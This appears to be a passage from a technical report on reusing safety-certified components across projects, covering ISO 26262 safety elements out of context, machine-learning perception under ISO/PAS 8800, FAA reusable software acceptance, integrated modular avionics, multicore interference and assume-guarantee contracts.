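Comparable use is harder to judge. Ladkin's sensor had worked perfectly in plants that occasionally became extremely hot. The new plant became that hot every day, which was still within the specification. New chips around the processor then reported several errors at once, a storage area overflowed, and the sensor failed about every two weeks, or roughly 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows. The old plants had always shut down after a hot spell. Nobody had thought of this as a protection, but restarting the software cleared the storage before it could overflow.

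Ladkin therefore objects to the standard's phrase "sufficiently similar" and wants the operating profile to be identical. No two real projects would have identical profiles, so someone still has to judge which differences matter. A later International Electrotechnical Commission specification, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), limits these claims to SIL 1 and SIL 2 and requires a description of the previous use. It also warns that hidden internal states can change how software behaves even when the recorded conditions are the same. Ferrell and Ferrell include people and procedures in the comparison, which is sensible because the accidents at Tyler depended on how fast the operator typed.

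Fault reporting also has to be reliable, and for the Therac-25 it was very poor. The law at the time did not require hospitals to report incidents, and a government study found that the FDA learned of less than 1 per cent of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. AECL told the Tyler physicist that it knew of no other overdoses, although it already knew about the one at Hamilton. At one clinic the machine reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, so operators learned to ignore them. Keeping good records can also put a supplier at a commercial disadvantage. Ladkin describes a careful supplier who loses a customer to a competitor whose records are much poorer and so would show fewer failures.

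Finally, the new project has to find out whether anything outside the component was hiding its faults. If so, it can keep that protection and treat it and the component as a single unit. If it drops the protection, it should count every time the protection acted as a failure of the component, as Borger did with the blown fuses. Similarly, if pilots at airport A could see the real runway and quietly ignored the runway-finding model's mistakes, a thousand safe landings there are good evidence about the pilots and the model together. To learn about the model alone, the operator at airport B would need a record of how often those pilots had to ignore it.

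## How do car suppliers certify a part before the car exists?

A company that makes processors or cameras for cars usually wants to sell them to several carmakers, and must start work before most of them have designed the cars. Its safety evidence therefore cannot refer to a real vehicle. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, lets the supplier assume a plausible vehicle, develop the part for it and write down the assumptions. A carmaker that buys the part must check that its own vehicle matches those assumptions. The standard calls such a part a safety element out of context (SEooC). AECL had no such list for the Therac-20 routines it reused in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine.

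According to ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline by German electronics manufacturers, no European or UN regulation requires ISO 26262. But most supply contracts do, and a carmaker sued over an accident in Germany may have to show that it used state-of-the-art methods. No official qualification existed for the assessors who judge compliance, so the industry relied on their experience and reputation.

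### Grading the risk

ISO 26262 grades a hazard on three scales: how badly it could injure someone (S0 to S3), how often the driving situation arises (E1 to E4) and how hard the harm would be to avoid (C0 to C3). Together these determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorous the development must be. The levels run from A up to D. Below A is QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary good practice is enough. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reproduce the standard's table of grades. As long as no scale is at zero, the table amounts to adding the three numbers:

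| S + E + C | Grade |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | QM |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 10 | ASIL D |

An ASIL therefore depends on a hazard in a particular vehicle, and a part gets one only through the safety requirements that engineers assign to it. In *Developments in ISO 26262*, Ward (2025), who heads functional safety at the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA, complains that people use the term too readily without its context. He also sees a "tick box" mentality among the standard's users.

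### Developing for an assumed vehicle

Normally the carmaker analyses the hazards of a complete function, such as steering, and works down to requirements for each part. The supplier of an SEooC has to guess the results of that work. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, describe much the same process as Intertek (2026), a testing company:

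1. The supplier assumes a vehicle function for the part, the hazards that could arise and the safety goals that a carmaker would set.
2. It derives safety requirements from these goals, each with an assumed ASIL.
3. It assumes a design for the rest of the vehicle, including the timing, the connections and any other devices that would catch the part's failures.
4. It develops and tests the part as rigorously as the assumed ASIL demands. It cannot test the whole vehicle, so it has to declare and justify every step it leaves out.
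5. It writes a safety manual, which lists the assumed requirements and the assumptions of use, and explains how to install, configure and test the part.
6. The integrator compares the assumed requirements with the real ones and confirms that each assumption of use holds.

The supplier's evidence counts only after the integrator has done this check. Intertek stresses that the ASIL becomes valid only after integration, so "ASIL B camera" in a catalogue means that the maker developed the camera as if for ASIL B.

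If an assumption turns out to be false, the integrator analyses the effect. According to Embitel, an engineering company, the integrator can accept the difference if the vehicle still meets its safety goals; otherwise, someone has to change the vehicle function, its safety concept or the part. ZVEI adds that the part may be unsuitable.

A part developed for many vehicles also tends to include functions that a given buyer doesn't need. ISO 26262 allows this if the integrator can ensure that they stay inactive. ZVEI argues against deleting them, because the resulting special version would no longer benefit from other customers' experience. Ariane 5's engineers kept the alignment program for a similar reason, but ZVEI also asks the integrator to show that nothing calls the unneeded code, for example by monitoring the order in which the software runs.

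### A camera for a car without a brake check

Suppose a supplier develops a camera module that detects vehicles ahead and requests emergency braking. The supplier's main worry is a false alarm on a fast road, which could make the car brake hard and be hit from behind. The supplier assumes grades of S3, E4 and C2 for this hazard. These add up to 9, so the requirement not to brake without cause is rated ASIL C.

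ISO 26262 lets engineers split a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent parts and develop each to a lower automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The supplier assumes that the car's brake controller will reject any request that a second sensor does not confirm, and that this independent check will be developed to ASIL A. The supplier can then develop its own module to ASIL B, which takes less work. Its safety manual lists three assumptions: the camera sits 1.3 metres above the road, the car's computer processes 30 frames a second, and the brake controller makes the independent check.

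A carmaker now wants to put the module in a new model. The height is easy to confirm with a tape measure. It matters because the module works out the distance *d* to a vehicle from its own height *h* and the angle *θ* at which it looks down to the vehicle's wheels:

d = h / tan θ

If the carmaker mounted the camera at 1.1 metres without changing the setting, the module would place a vehicle 40 metres away at about 47 metres and brake too late. The frame rate, which is also easy to measure, matters because the module waits until it has detected a vehicle in three successive frames. That takes 0.1 seconds at 30 frames a second. At 10 frames a second it would take 0.3 seconds, and a car at 108 km/h would cover an extra six metres.

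The new car passes both checks, but it has no second sensor, and its brake controller acts on any correctly formatted request. The supplier's test results are still accurate, but the safety argument no longer holds because it now relies on an ASIL B module alone to meet an ASIL C requirement.

The carmaker could add a radar and a check in the brake controller. The check would need to use the radar's data, because a bad camera image could cause errors in both the module and a check based on that image. Or the supplier could develop the module to ASIL C. Much of the existing evidence would still be useful, but the supplier would have to add the analysis and testing that ASIL C requires. It would also have to maintain a second version, so it might refuse to do this for a small order.

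The carmaker could also argue that the new model needs only a lower ASIL. If it were a delivery vehicle for industrial sites, with a top speed of 20 km/h, a false alarm might cause only light injuries. The grades would then be S1, E4 and C2, which add up to 7, or ASIL A. The module's ASIL B evidence would be more than enough, even without the brake check. But the grades have to come from an analysis of the new vehicle, because a shuttle bus with the same top speed might carry standing passengers, and hard braking could throw them to the floor.

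The module's accident-free record in other cars would not help much, because the brake checks in those cars may have been catching its false alarms.

### Reusing software that already exists

An SEooC is a part that somebody developed for reuse. ISO 26262 has two other routes for parts that already exist.

| Route | Typical case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SEooC | The supplier followed ISO 26262 for an assumed vehicle | Analyses and tests at the assumed ASIL, a safety manual, and the integrator's check of the assumptions |
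| Qualification of existing software | The developer may not have followed ISO 26262 or planned for reuse | Evidence that the software meets the new project's safety requirements at their ASIL, without interfering with other software |
| Proven in use | The part has a long service record | Records of the same version in use, measured against numerical targets |

The routes draw on different sources of evidence, but the integrator always has to show how that evidence applies to the new vehicle. Ward insists that engineers must show that an existing component is suitable, even if it is an SEooC. They need to know whether it can meet its assigned safety requirements at the right ASIL, and whether it has the properties the design depends on, such as not corrupting other programs' memory.

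Ward also notes that the standard's qualification route was written for historical uses, while companies now want to reuse much more complex software, such as Linux. ISO/PAS 8926, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (2024), supplements the standard for such cases. Engineers classify the software, analyse the impact of using it and, for one class, evaluate its suitability and verify the way they use it. One criterion in ISO's summary of the document, *Road vehicles* (2024), is whether the software needs external safety mechanisms to catch its failures.

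The proven-in-use route is poorly suited to trained models. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) compares five ways to fit machine learning into the existing standards and rates this route as one of the cheapest, because engineers mostly collect and evaluate data. But the program and the processor must stay the same throughout the recorded period of use, which under IEC 61508 is a year or more, so a team that retrained its model every few months would never complete the record.

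### What machine learning adds

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a camera model can miss a pedestrian in low sun even when its hardware and software are working as designed. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for conditions that reveal a function's limitations and for ways drivers might foreseeably misuse it. They then decide how much risk is acceptable, for example by requiring that the function be at least as safe as a competent human driver. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how engineers turn such a criterion into measurable targets for simulations and road tests.

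ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends both standards to AI. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. Its introduction says AI has too many uses, and is changing too quickly, for detailed requirements that would suit every case, so the document asks engineers for a safety argument specific to the project. Hazard analysis remains the job of the people responsible for the whole vehicle, so a supplier can follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and still need a carmaker, or an assumption about one, to know which errors would be dangerous.

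Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI, the British standards body. A model finds road signs in video from a self-driving car. The engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles of driving. From this, and from assumptions about the car, they derive three requirements for the model:

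- It must correctly detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid reporting one with a probability above 99 per cent per frame.
- It must place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Whether these figures are acceptable depends heavily on the rest of the car. Hawkins does not give a frame rate, but at 30 frames a second, a false report in 1 per cent of frames would mean 18 false reports a minute. That could be tolerable only if the car's decision software waits for the same report in several frames before acting. An integrator whose software does not do this could not use the model safely on the same evidence.

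The 80 metres depends on the car's maximum speed and its braking in bad conditions. Leaving aside any reaction time, a vehicle that slows at a steady rate *a* can stop within a distance *d* from a speed of:

v = √(2ad)

A vehicle that brakes at 3 metres per second squared can stop within 80 metres from about 79 km/h. A heavier vehicle that brakes at only 2 metres per second squared could stop within that distance from about 64 km/h. The model's measured accuracy would not change, but the heavier vehicle might need it to detect signs farther away than anyone had tested.

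The example also involves reuse. The car is for British roads, but the 52,000 or so training images were taken in Germany with a different camera. Hawkins accepts the camera because it performs comparably and its images have the same resolution. This seems a little hasty, because according to one of the project's own notes, the images should also reflect where the camera sits on the car. The engineers remove German signs that British roads don't have, but Hawkins does not describe adding any British signs that are missing from German roads.

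The engineers also start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, because the driving scenes are similar enough to save computing time and effort in training. They do not reuse the truck's safety evidence, so the new project has to produce its own test results. They train the network further, choose among many candidate versions and test the selected one on images prepared by people outside the development team.

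The tests showed that the model keeps the required accuracy up to a haze setting of 0.5 on their scale, a result that would be very useful in a safety manual. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report any part of the input range where a model does not meet its requirements, which is close to the "declaration of limitation" that the Ariane 5 inquiry wanted. An integrator would still need to know what thickness of real fog corresponds to 0.5.

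### Hazards without a fault

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue that it would be a mistake for a supplier to skip most of this work because its AI part is graded QM. They give the example of a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on motorways, and uses perception software to decide whether the car is on one. The software mistakes a similar road nearby for a motorway, so the system offers to take over the steering. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

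Under ISO 26262, Abbaspour and colleagues grade this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, so the function is QM. They also note that the driver is responsible for using the function only where it is safe. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard calls for a further assessment of the remaining risk, because someone could be hurt and the situation is not always easy to control. The hazard arises because the model has learned to recognize motorways imperfectly, not because part of the system has broken.

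The example shows convincingly that a QM grade does not rule out a hazard, but it does not show how often such hazards occur. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high but do not measure it. Their proposed requirements also need to be clearer. One requires the software to be right at least 99 per cent of the time and to make no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another requires at least five confidence estimates a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. If each estimate counted as a classification, 99 per cent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The two limits presumably count different things, but an integrator could not tell from the requirement what each one counts.

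The main danger in reusing perception software is that its QM grade may come from an earlier vehicle in which the driver kept both hands on the wheel. If a carmaker moves the software into a hands-off system, the old grade provides little information about the new risk.

### Complaints and replies

Critics have complained about vague assumptions since the standard's early years. In *Safety Element out of Context* (2012), Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues found that requirements based on assumptions are inherently ambiguous, which makes it hard to decide who in the supply chain is responsible for what. The group, which included engineers from Audi and the chipmaker Infineon, proposed improving the method. Šljivo and colleagues, writing before the 2018 edition, objected that the standard specified what information integrators need but not how to capture and validate the assumptions. They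 proposed writing the assumptions as formal contracts.

The existing guidance on safety elements out of context (SEooCs) is not binding. ZVEI refers readers to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) for a description of SEooCs, but that part is purely informative. If it conflicts with another part of the standard, the other part prevails.

Suppliers reply that the duties are clear enough. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip manufacturer Microchip, defines assumptions of use and says that all of them "shall be verified". ZVEI gives the integrator the same duty. Intertek, which sells advice on SEooCs, thinks the safety manual avoids ambiguity because it sets out what the supplier guarantees and what the carmaker must guarantee in return. Suppliers also have a good reason to keep assumptions general, since the part is meant to fit more than one car.

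These replies establish who has to check the assumption, but it may still be too vague to check. In the camera example, everyone would agree that the carmaker must provide an "independent brake check", but they might disagree about whether it can share a power supply with the camera or how quickly it must reject a false request. The supplier could remove most of this doubt by stating which components the check and the camera must not share and the longest delay allowed, while still leaving carmakers free to choose the sensor.

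Intertek reports that integrators often neglect the safety manual, and that most integration problems come from violating assumptions documented in it. ZVEI warns that buyers easily overlook the work involved. The length of the manuals may be partly to blame, as may the belief that a part labeled with an ASIL needs no further work.

Intertek also warns against carrying an SEooC into another industry unchanged. Standards for robots and factory machinery include similar concepts for pre-assessed components but do not formally recognise the SEooC process. The integrator would have to revalidate the assumptions and rewrite the safety case.

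ISO is preparing a new edition of ISO 26262 and began twelve-week ballots on drafts of two relevant parts on 14 October 2026. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) keeps the qualification of existing software and the proven-in-use argument. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026) remains informative, so any advice it gives on SEooCs will still not be binding. In July, the consultancy Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) forecast this stage for the end of 2027 and publication for the second quarter of 2028, so the new edition may come earlier than forecast. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) listed artificial intelligence among the topics the new edition needed to cover. Omnex still lists the validation of machine learning, including its training data, as a gap for the committees to address.

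## What credit does aviation give a component approved in another aircraft?

A flight software supplier who wants credit under AC 20-148, the FAA's 2004 circular on reusable software, has to begin with a real project, because the FAA writes its acceptance letter only after a first approval. The evidence therefore comes from a system that has been built, although the next system may be quite different. A car supplier, by contrast, can develop a part for an assumed vehicle before any real one exists.

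Before the circular, developers could either repeat the work for each new system or trace the old data back through the earlier approval and argue that it still applied. Both options were awkward when the next system belonged to another company. Frank McCormick, a certification consultant, told Aviation Today in 2005 that the second company had needed some form of access to all the original data, which was typically proprietary.

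### Credit for each objective

Flight software usually has to meet the objectives of DO-178B, an industry standard from 1992, or of its successor, DO-178C. One objective is that the software's requirements are accurate and consistent. The number of objectives depends on the software level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where a failure would not affect safety. AC 20-148 still refers to DO-178B.

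For every objective that applies, the FAA asks the developer to state:

- whether it seeks full, partial or no credit
- what it assumes about how the integrator will use the component
- which documents and results show compliance
- what work the integrator still has to do

Full credit means the developer's data satisfy the objective completely and the assumptions hold. If the integrator has to do anything more than confirm the assumptions, the credit is partial, even if the developer has explained exactly what to do. If an assumption is false, the integrator gets no credit for that objective.

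Suppose a company developed an operating system for one aircraft's display computer, and an integrator wants to run the same source code on a different processor. A simplified version of the developer's table might look like this, with a final column for the new project:

| Objective | Credit sought | Assumption | Developer's evidence | On the new processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operating system's requirements are accurate and consistent | Full | The integrator uses the same version | Requirements and review records | Credit stands |
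| The source code follows the coding standard | Full | Nobody edits the source code | Code reviews | Credit stands |
| Tests exercise every statement in the code | Full | Source code, compiler, compiler options and processor stay the same | Coverage measurements | Credit lapses; the integrator repeats the analysis |
| The compiled program meets its requirements | Partial | Compiler and compiler options stay the same | Test cases and expected results | The integrator recompiles the program and reruns the tests |
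| The program fits the computer's time and memory | Partial | The computer has a stated amount of memory and a suitable timer | Figures for the operating system alone | The integrator measures all the software together |
| The software's requirements agree with those of the aircraft system | None | None | None | The integrator does all the work |

Most of the evidence that carries over concerns what people wrote before they compiled the program. Compiling the same source code for a different processor produces different instructions, so the old test results no longer apply to the program that will fly. The integrator can still reuse the test cases, which can save a lot of work.

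According to the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013), a processor from the same family does not automatically count as the same hardware, so choosing one may not avoid the retesting. If the hardware is not identical, the applicant has to explain how the software will meet every objective. Applicants will often have to do this because aircraft computer parts quickly become obsolete.

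### What the acceptance letter allows

The letter identifies the exact version of the component, the computer it ran on, its software level and its known limitations. If a later project uses that version within those limits, and nobody finds a new safety, installation, operational, functional or performance concern, the FAA does not have to review the component's data again. It still reviews the integrator's plans and contacts the office that first accepted the component.

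A letter does not cover a modified component. The companies involved must analyse what the change affects and get the new version accepted as part of another project. The FAA's examples of potentially harmful changes include one that leaves a timing margin of less than 10 per cent. Suppose a program has 10 milliseconds to finish and takes 8.6, a margin of 14 per cent. Even a correct bug fix would cut the margin to 8 per cent if it added 0.6 milliseconds. An integrator who changes the component without the developer's help becomes responsible for meeting its objectives.

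The FAA did not intend to write letters for older software just because it met DO-178B. Aviation Today explained that such software may contain assumptions from its first use, giving the example of a graphics library that draws the horizon on a pilot's display. If its developers assumed that the aircraft would never bank more than 90 degrees, the library could work perfectly in every aircraft that stays within that limit and still be unsuitable for one that rolls further. A similar limit destroyed Ariane 5. The FAA's table has a column for such limits, but developers can record only the assumptions they have noticed.

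### What the developer cannot show alone

The FAA lists several kinds of verification that a developer typically cannot complete, because they depend on the integrator's choices:

- Integration tests run the component with the other software and hardware of the new system, which the developer may not have.
- Timing depends on the processor's speed and on how often other programs interrupt the component or make it wait.
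- Memory use depends on what else the integrator loads onto the computer.
- The stack, which holds data for a program's unfinished calls, has to be large enough for the whole chain of calls. If an application needs 3 kilobytes, its call to the operating system needs 1 and an interrupt needs another half, a 4-kilobyte stack will overflow. The operating system's developer knows only part of this total.
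- Data coupling means that components depend on each other's data. The developer cannot check whether an unknown application will overwrite a value that the component is still using.
- Control coupling means that one component affects whether or when another runs. This depends on which applications call the operating system, and in what order.
- Robustness is the ability to cope with unexpected inputs. The developer can test many of these, but the rest of the system determines which ones arrive and what happens after the component rejects them.
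- Partitioning stops one program's faults from affecting another. It relies on the computer's memory protection and on how the integrator configures it.

As with car parts, the integrator also has to keep any unneeded functions inactive, though the developer can explain how to deactivate them.

The developer must also disclose open problem reports, which describe known faults it has not fixed. The integrator then works out whether those faults matter in the new system. For example, a clock that fails after 30 days of continuous operation may be harmless in an aircraft that its crew switches off every night, but dangerous in one that stays powered for weeks.

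Some faults appear only after delivery. The FAA therefore requires the developer to keep a list of every company that buys or uses the component, and to agree with them on a way to share reports of problems in service. Integrators report problems to the developer and to the authority that wrote the letter. Before reusing the component, the next integrator checks the component's service history for safety problems. Such a system would have helped the hospitals that used the Therac-25.

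A component may lose its reusable status if the FAA issues an airworthiness directive (a binding order to correct an unsafe condition) for any system that contains it. Under the 2013 circular, the FAA can also cancel the letter for a component that contributed to an accident. Cancellation prevents new projects from using that version until someone deals with the problem, but it does not ground aircraft that already have it.

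### Did the procedure save work?

The first letter, in January 2005, was for a fairly small component, a program that digitizes and compresses speech for aircraft radios. Aviation Today reported that the software company LynuxWorks was seeking a level A letter for an operating system, a much harder task. A LynuxWorks executive estimated that one person could review about 20 lines of code a day at this level of scrutiny. The core of such a system may have 100,000 to 200,000 lines, so one reviewer would need 5,000 to 10,000 working days, or roughly 20 to 40 years.

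Reuse without a letter was also expensive. An engineering manager at the avionics company Rockwell Collins said that moving software to a project under a different FAA office could take more than half the effort of the first certification. But BAE Systems considered the new procedure for one set of flight controls and found that it would cost more than the traditional approach. Its director of software engineering would have been happier to go first with four or five very similar applications. If preparing a component for reuse adds a cost *E* to the first project and saves *S* on each later one, the number of later projects *n* has to satisfy:

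n > E/S

One company may bear *E* while another, possibly a competitor, saves *S*. In 2009 Jeppesen said its letter was only the second, which suggests that few companies thought the procedure was worth the effort. Companies could still reuse software in other ways. Honeywell, for example, obtained an authorization for the entire software package of one of its avionics systems.

### Several functions on one computer

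Aircraft designers traditionally gave each function, such as the autopilot, its own computer. This required a lot of hardware, but faults had few ways to spread. In integrated modular avionics (IMA), several functions share a computer.

The operating system gives each application a partition, which typically consists of a private area of memory and a fixed share of processor time. If a maintenance program shares a computer with the autopilot, for example, the computer blocks it from writing to the autopilot's memory. If the maintenance program gets stuck in a loop, the operating system interrupts it at the end of its time slot and runs the autopilot on schedule.

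The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft replacement for the 2013 circular, describes how partitioning can support reuse. A system is "composable" if engineers can add an application without invalidating what they have already verified about the others. They can then verify applications separately and take credit for that work when combining them.

DO-297, an industry standard from 2005, divides the acceptance of an IMA system into four stages:

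1. Engineers show that a module, such as a processor unit with its operating system, provides the services and protections that applications need.
2. They show that each application works on the module and respects its usage domain, the stated conditions for using it.
3. They configure the whole system and show that the applications work together within the available resources.
4. They install the system in the aircraft and complete the remaining tests.

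The standard treats changes and reuse as two further tasks. EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)*, the European counterpart of the American circular, also relies on DO-297.

The FAA will not accept a later stage until the stages it depends on are complete. It writes reusable acceptance letters for modules and applications, but not for a whole integrated modular avionics (IMA) system or its installation. If a component does not depend on the aircraft, as with an operating system, the FAA may write the letter before it certifies the aircraft, but there must still be a real certification project.

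Hardware evidence has similar limits. A unit that passed its vibration tests for an aeroplane may face different vibration in a helicopter, so the integrator has to justify the difference or repeat the test. Parts that are each approved may still form an unapproved combination. The FAA strongly recommends that the system check its own hardware and software versions and warn of any mismatch in a way that prevents the aircraft from departing.

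### Rushby's conditions for modular certification

A few years before DO-297 appeared, Rushby (2001), a computer scientist at SRI International, concluded in *Modular Certification* that engineers could not, in general, certify a component and an aircraft separately and then combine the results.

His example was Concorde's tyres. A tyre's normal connections to the aircraft are easy to list: it carries weight, grips the runway and gives off heat after the wheels retract. But a disintegrating tyre can also damage the fuel tanks in the wing, which no description of those connections would include. The same tyre might not pose this hazard on another aircraft, and engineers can find out only by examining the two together.

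Rushby thought a narrower form of modular certification was possible, in which engineers certify each program for a given aircraft using only assumptions about the other programs. This requires partitioning, so that a faulty program can affect others only by sending them bad data or performing its own function badly. Otherwise, engineers would have to consider every way one program might corrupt another.

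It also requires assume-guarantee reasoning. Take an engine controller and a thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. Engineers verify the reverser on the assumption that the controller sends correct data, and they verify the controller on some assumption about the reverser. This reasoning is circular, and it can be invalid if done carelessly. One way to make it valid is to show that both programs start correctly, and that each behaves correctly at any moment if the other has behaved correctly at every earlier moment. Neither program can then be the first to fail, so both keep behaving correctly.

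That is enough to show that the programs work together normally, but certification also has to consider failures. Rushby therefore wanted engineers to state what each program still guarantees when something has gone wrong. They would put these guarantees on numbered levels, with 0 for normal behaviour and higher numbers for worse conditions. Each program has to perform its own function safely and keep its stated guarantees under all the faults that its designers expect it to withstand. It also has to meet a condition that he called controlled failure:

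If a program's internal faults are at level *i*, and all the programs it interacts with deliver guarantees at level *i* or better, then it must also deliver a guarantee at level *i* or better.

Suppose the engine controller loses a sensor and falls to level 1, so it sends the reverser old data. The reverser detects this and stays closed, which is its own level 1 behaviour. If the controller then responded to the closed reverser by shutting down the engine, the aircraft would have lost an engine because of one lost sensor. The condition rules out this kind of cascading failure.

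Rushby also recommended that programs not control each other's progress. If the controller waits for the reverser to acknowledge each message, a failed reverser can stop the controller. It is safer for the controller to send its data and carry on, while the reverser checks that the data are recent.

This analysis explains convincingly how to certify programs separately for the same aircraft, but it helps less with moving a program to a different one. The new aircraft may have different hazards, so engineers have to check again that the program performs its function safely there. They also have to consider effects that pass through the aircraft itself, which Rushby's *Compositional Certification* identifies as a separate path for interaction. For example, two programs that never exchange data might both move control surfaces, and each would respond to motion the other caused. Rushby's *Modular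 Certification Research Activities* also notes that modules may be larger and more dependent on each other than those the FAA's reuse procedure was written for.

### Multicore processors

A single-core processor runs only one application at a time, so fixed time slots separate applications fairly well. A multicore processor runs several at once. Each application may have its own core and a private area of memory, but the cores usually share the connection to main memory. They may also share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.

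An application on one core can fill the shared cache and push out data that a second application needs. The second application then runs slower because it has to fetch that data from main memory, where it may have to wait behind other requests. This can happen even though neither application has accessed the other's data.

*Timing Analysis of Undocumented Multicore Processors (2019)*, a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University, collects published slowdowns from interference of about 3 times to 103 times. On a standard set of test programs, the largest slowdown was 5.5 times with one interfering program, 8.4 times with two and 12 times with three. Ordinary flight software would probably cause less interference than these tests did, but engineers have to plan for the worst case. With a 12-times slowdown, a program that takes 2 milliseconds alone would take 24 milliseconds and miss a 10-millisecond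 deadline.

Dividing the cache between programs reduces interference but does not eliminate it. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) reports that programs on two Arm-based chips still slowed each other down by competing for access to main memory. With one method of dividing the cache, memory traffic began to rise when the interfering program's data was still much smaller than the whole cache. This is expected because a program with a smaller share of the cache has to use main memory more often.

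The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) covers processors with at least two active cores and software or hardware at level A, B or C. Its test for time partitioning is that no application may use more than its allotted time, whether the other cores are idle or all busy. Applicants can verify applications separately if they show that their platform meets this test and protects each application's memory and other resources.

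On platforms without robust partitioning, applicants can test an application separately only if they have prevented or limited interference from other software on the processor. They have to test the remaining software on the actual processor, with all the other software running in its final configuration. The FAA considers simulation less reliable for this because the interference happens inside proprietary mechanisms. If no software on the processor is above level C and the safety analysis does not require robust partitioning, applicants may skip the interference analysis, but then they cannot test applications separately.

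The operating system in the earlier example could therefore keep its credit for requirements and source code on a multicore processor, but its old timing measurements would be of little use. Even after the integrator repeats them, a manufacturer who later adds an application to a spare core may have to measure the existing applications again, even though they haven't changed.

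## Can assumptions be written so that a new project can check them?

The safety manual for a car part and the FAA's credit table both list assumptions in ordinary prose. Engineers on the new project have to find each one, work out what it means and decide whether it holds. A contract states the same assumptions precisely enough for an engineer, and sometimes a computer, to check them against the new design.

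Meyer's contracts, which he and Jézéquel thought would probably have saved Ariane 5, applied to single routines in a program. Researchers have since extended the idea to whole components, including physical ones, so a contract can now describe quantities that change continuously, such as speed. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) sets out the theory at book length.

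### The formulas

A contract C = (A, G) consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G. Both are sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a record of how all the relevant quantities change during one run of the system. A contains the behaviours in which the component's surroundings meet its conditions, and G contains the behaviours in which the component does what its developer promised.

If M is the set of behaviours that the component allows, the component satisfies the contract when:

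M ∩ A ⊆ G

In other words, the guarantee holds whenever the surroundings meet the assumption. The developer can show this without knowing who will buy the component. The integrator then has to show that the new system, which allows the set of behaviours E, always meets the assumption:

E ⊆ A

Together, these results imply that M ∩ E ⊆ G, so the guarantee holds in the new system. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) defines both checks and uses a proof-checking program to confirm that the theory is sound.

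One contract may replace another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A component built to C₂ can therefore take the place of one built to C₁ if:

A₁ ⊆ A₂ and G₂ ⊆ G₁

A stronger guarantee allows fewer behaviours, so it is a smaller set. Suppose a car needs a distance sensor that works between −10 and 40 °C and is accurate to within 2 metres. A sensor that works between −20 and 50 °C and is accurate to within 1 metre meets this requirement, but one accurate to within 10 centimetres does not if its maker guarantees that accuracy only above freezing.

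For this comparison to work, each guarantee G must also include every behaviour outside its own assumption A (written ¬A). Researchers call this the saturated form and write it as G ∪ ¬A. Adding these behaviours does not change which components satisfy the contract.

When an integrator connects two components, each becomes part of the other's surroundings. If both contracts are in saturated form, the combined contract is:

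G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The first line means that both guarantees hold. The second line means that the integrator has to meet both assumptions but can use the two guarantees to do so. Suppose a camera reports accurate distances if its lens is clean, and a brake controller stops the car in time if it receives accurate distances and the brakes work. The integrator has to provide a clean lens and working brakes, but not accurate distances, because the camera supplies those. According to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), the combined contract is the strongest one that a system is sure to satisfy if each component satisfies its own.

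### Circular reasoning

Using one component's guarantee to meet another's assumption is risky when the two components depend on each other. Suppose a truck's brake controller copies the state of the trailer's brakes, while the trailer's controller copies the truck's. Each controller's contract is that its own brakes stay off if the other's are off. Both controllers satisfy their contracts even if all the brakes are on, so an engineer can't conclude from the contracts that the brakes stay off.

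The formula for combining contracts avoids this mistake. It implies only that the truck's brakes and the trailer's are both off or both on. The engineer assumed one guarantee in order to prove the other, then forgot that it was an assumption.

Circular reasoning can work if each component relies only on what the other did earlier, as with Rushby's engine controller and thrust reverser. If each brake controller copies what the other did a moment earlier, and both start with the brakes off, neither can be the first to brake. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) adds a further condition: a component must not do something that looks acceptable now but makes its guarantee impossible to keep later. Engineers can also start with a property that one component has without any assumption about the other, and build on that. *Compositional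 Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) proves a rule of this kind for systems whose behaviour is partly random.

### When the assumption is false

A contract amounts to the statement "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold", which is true whenever an assumption is false. A component used outside its assumptions therefore satisfies its contract whatever it does. For example, if a camera's contract assumes a clean lens and mud covers the lens, the camera can miss every pedestrian without violating the contract.

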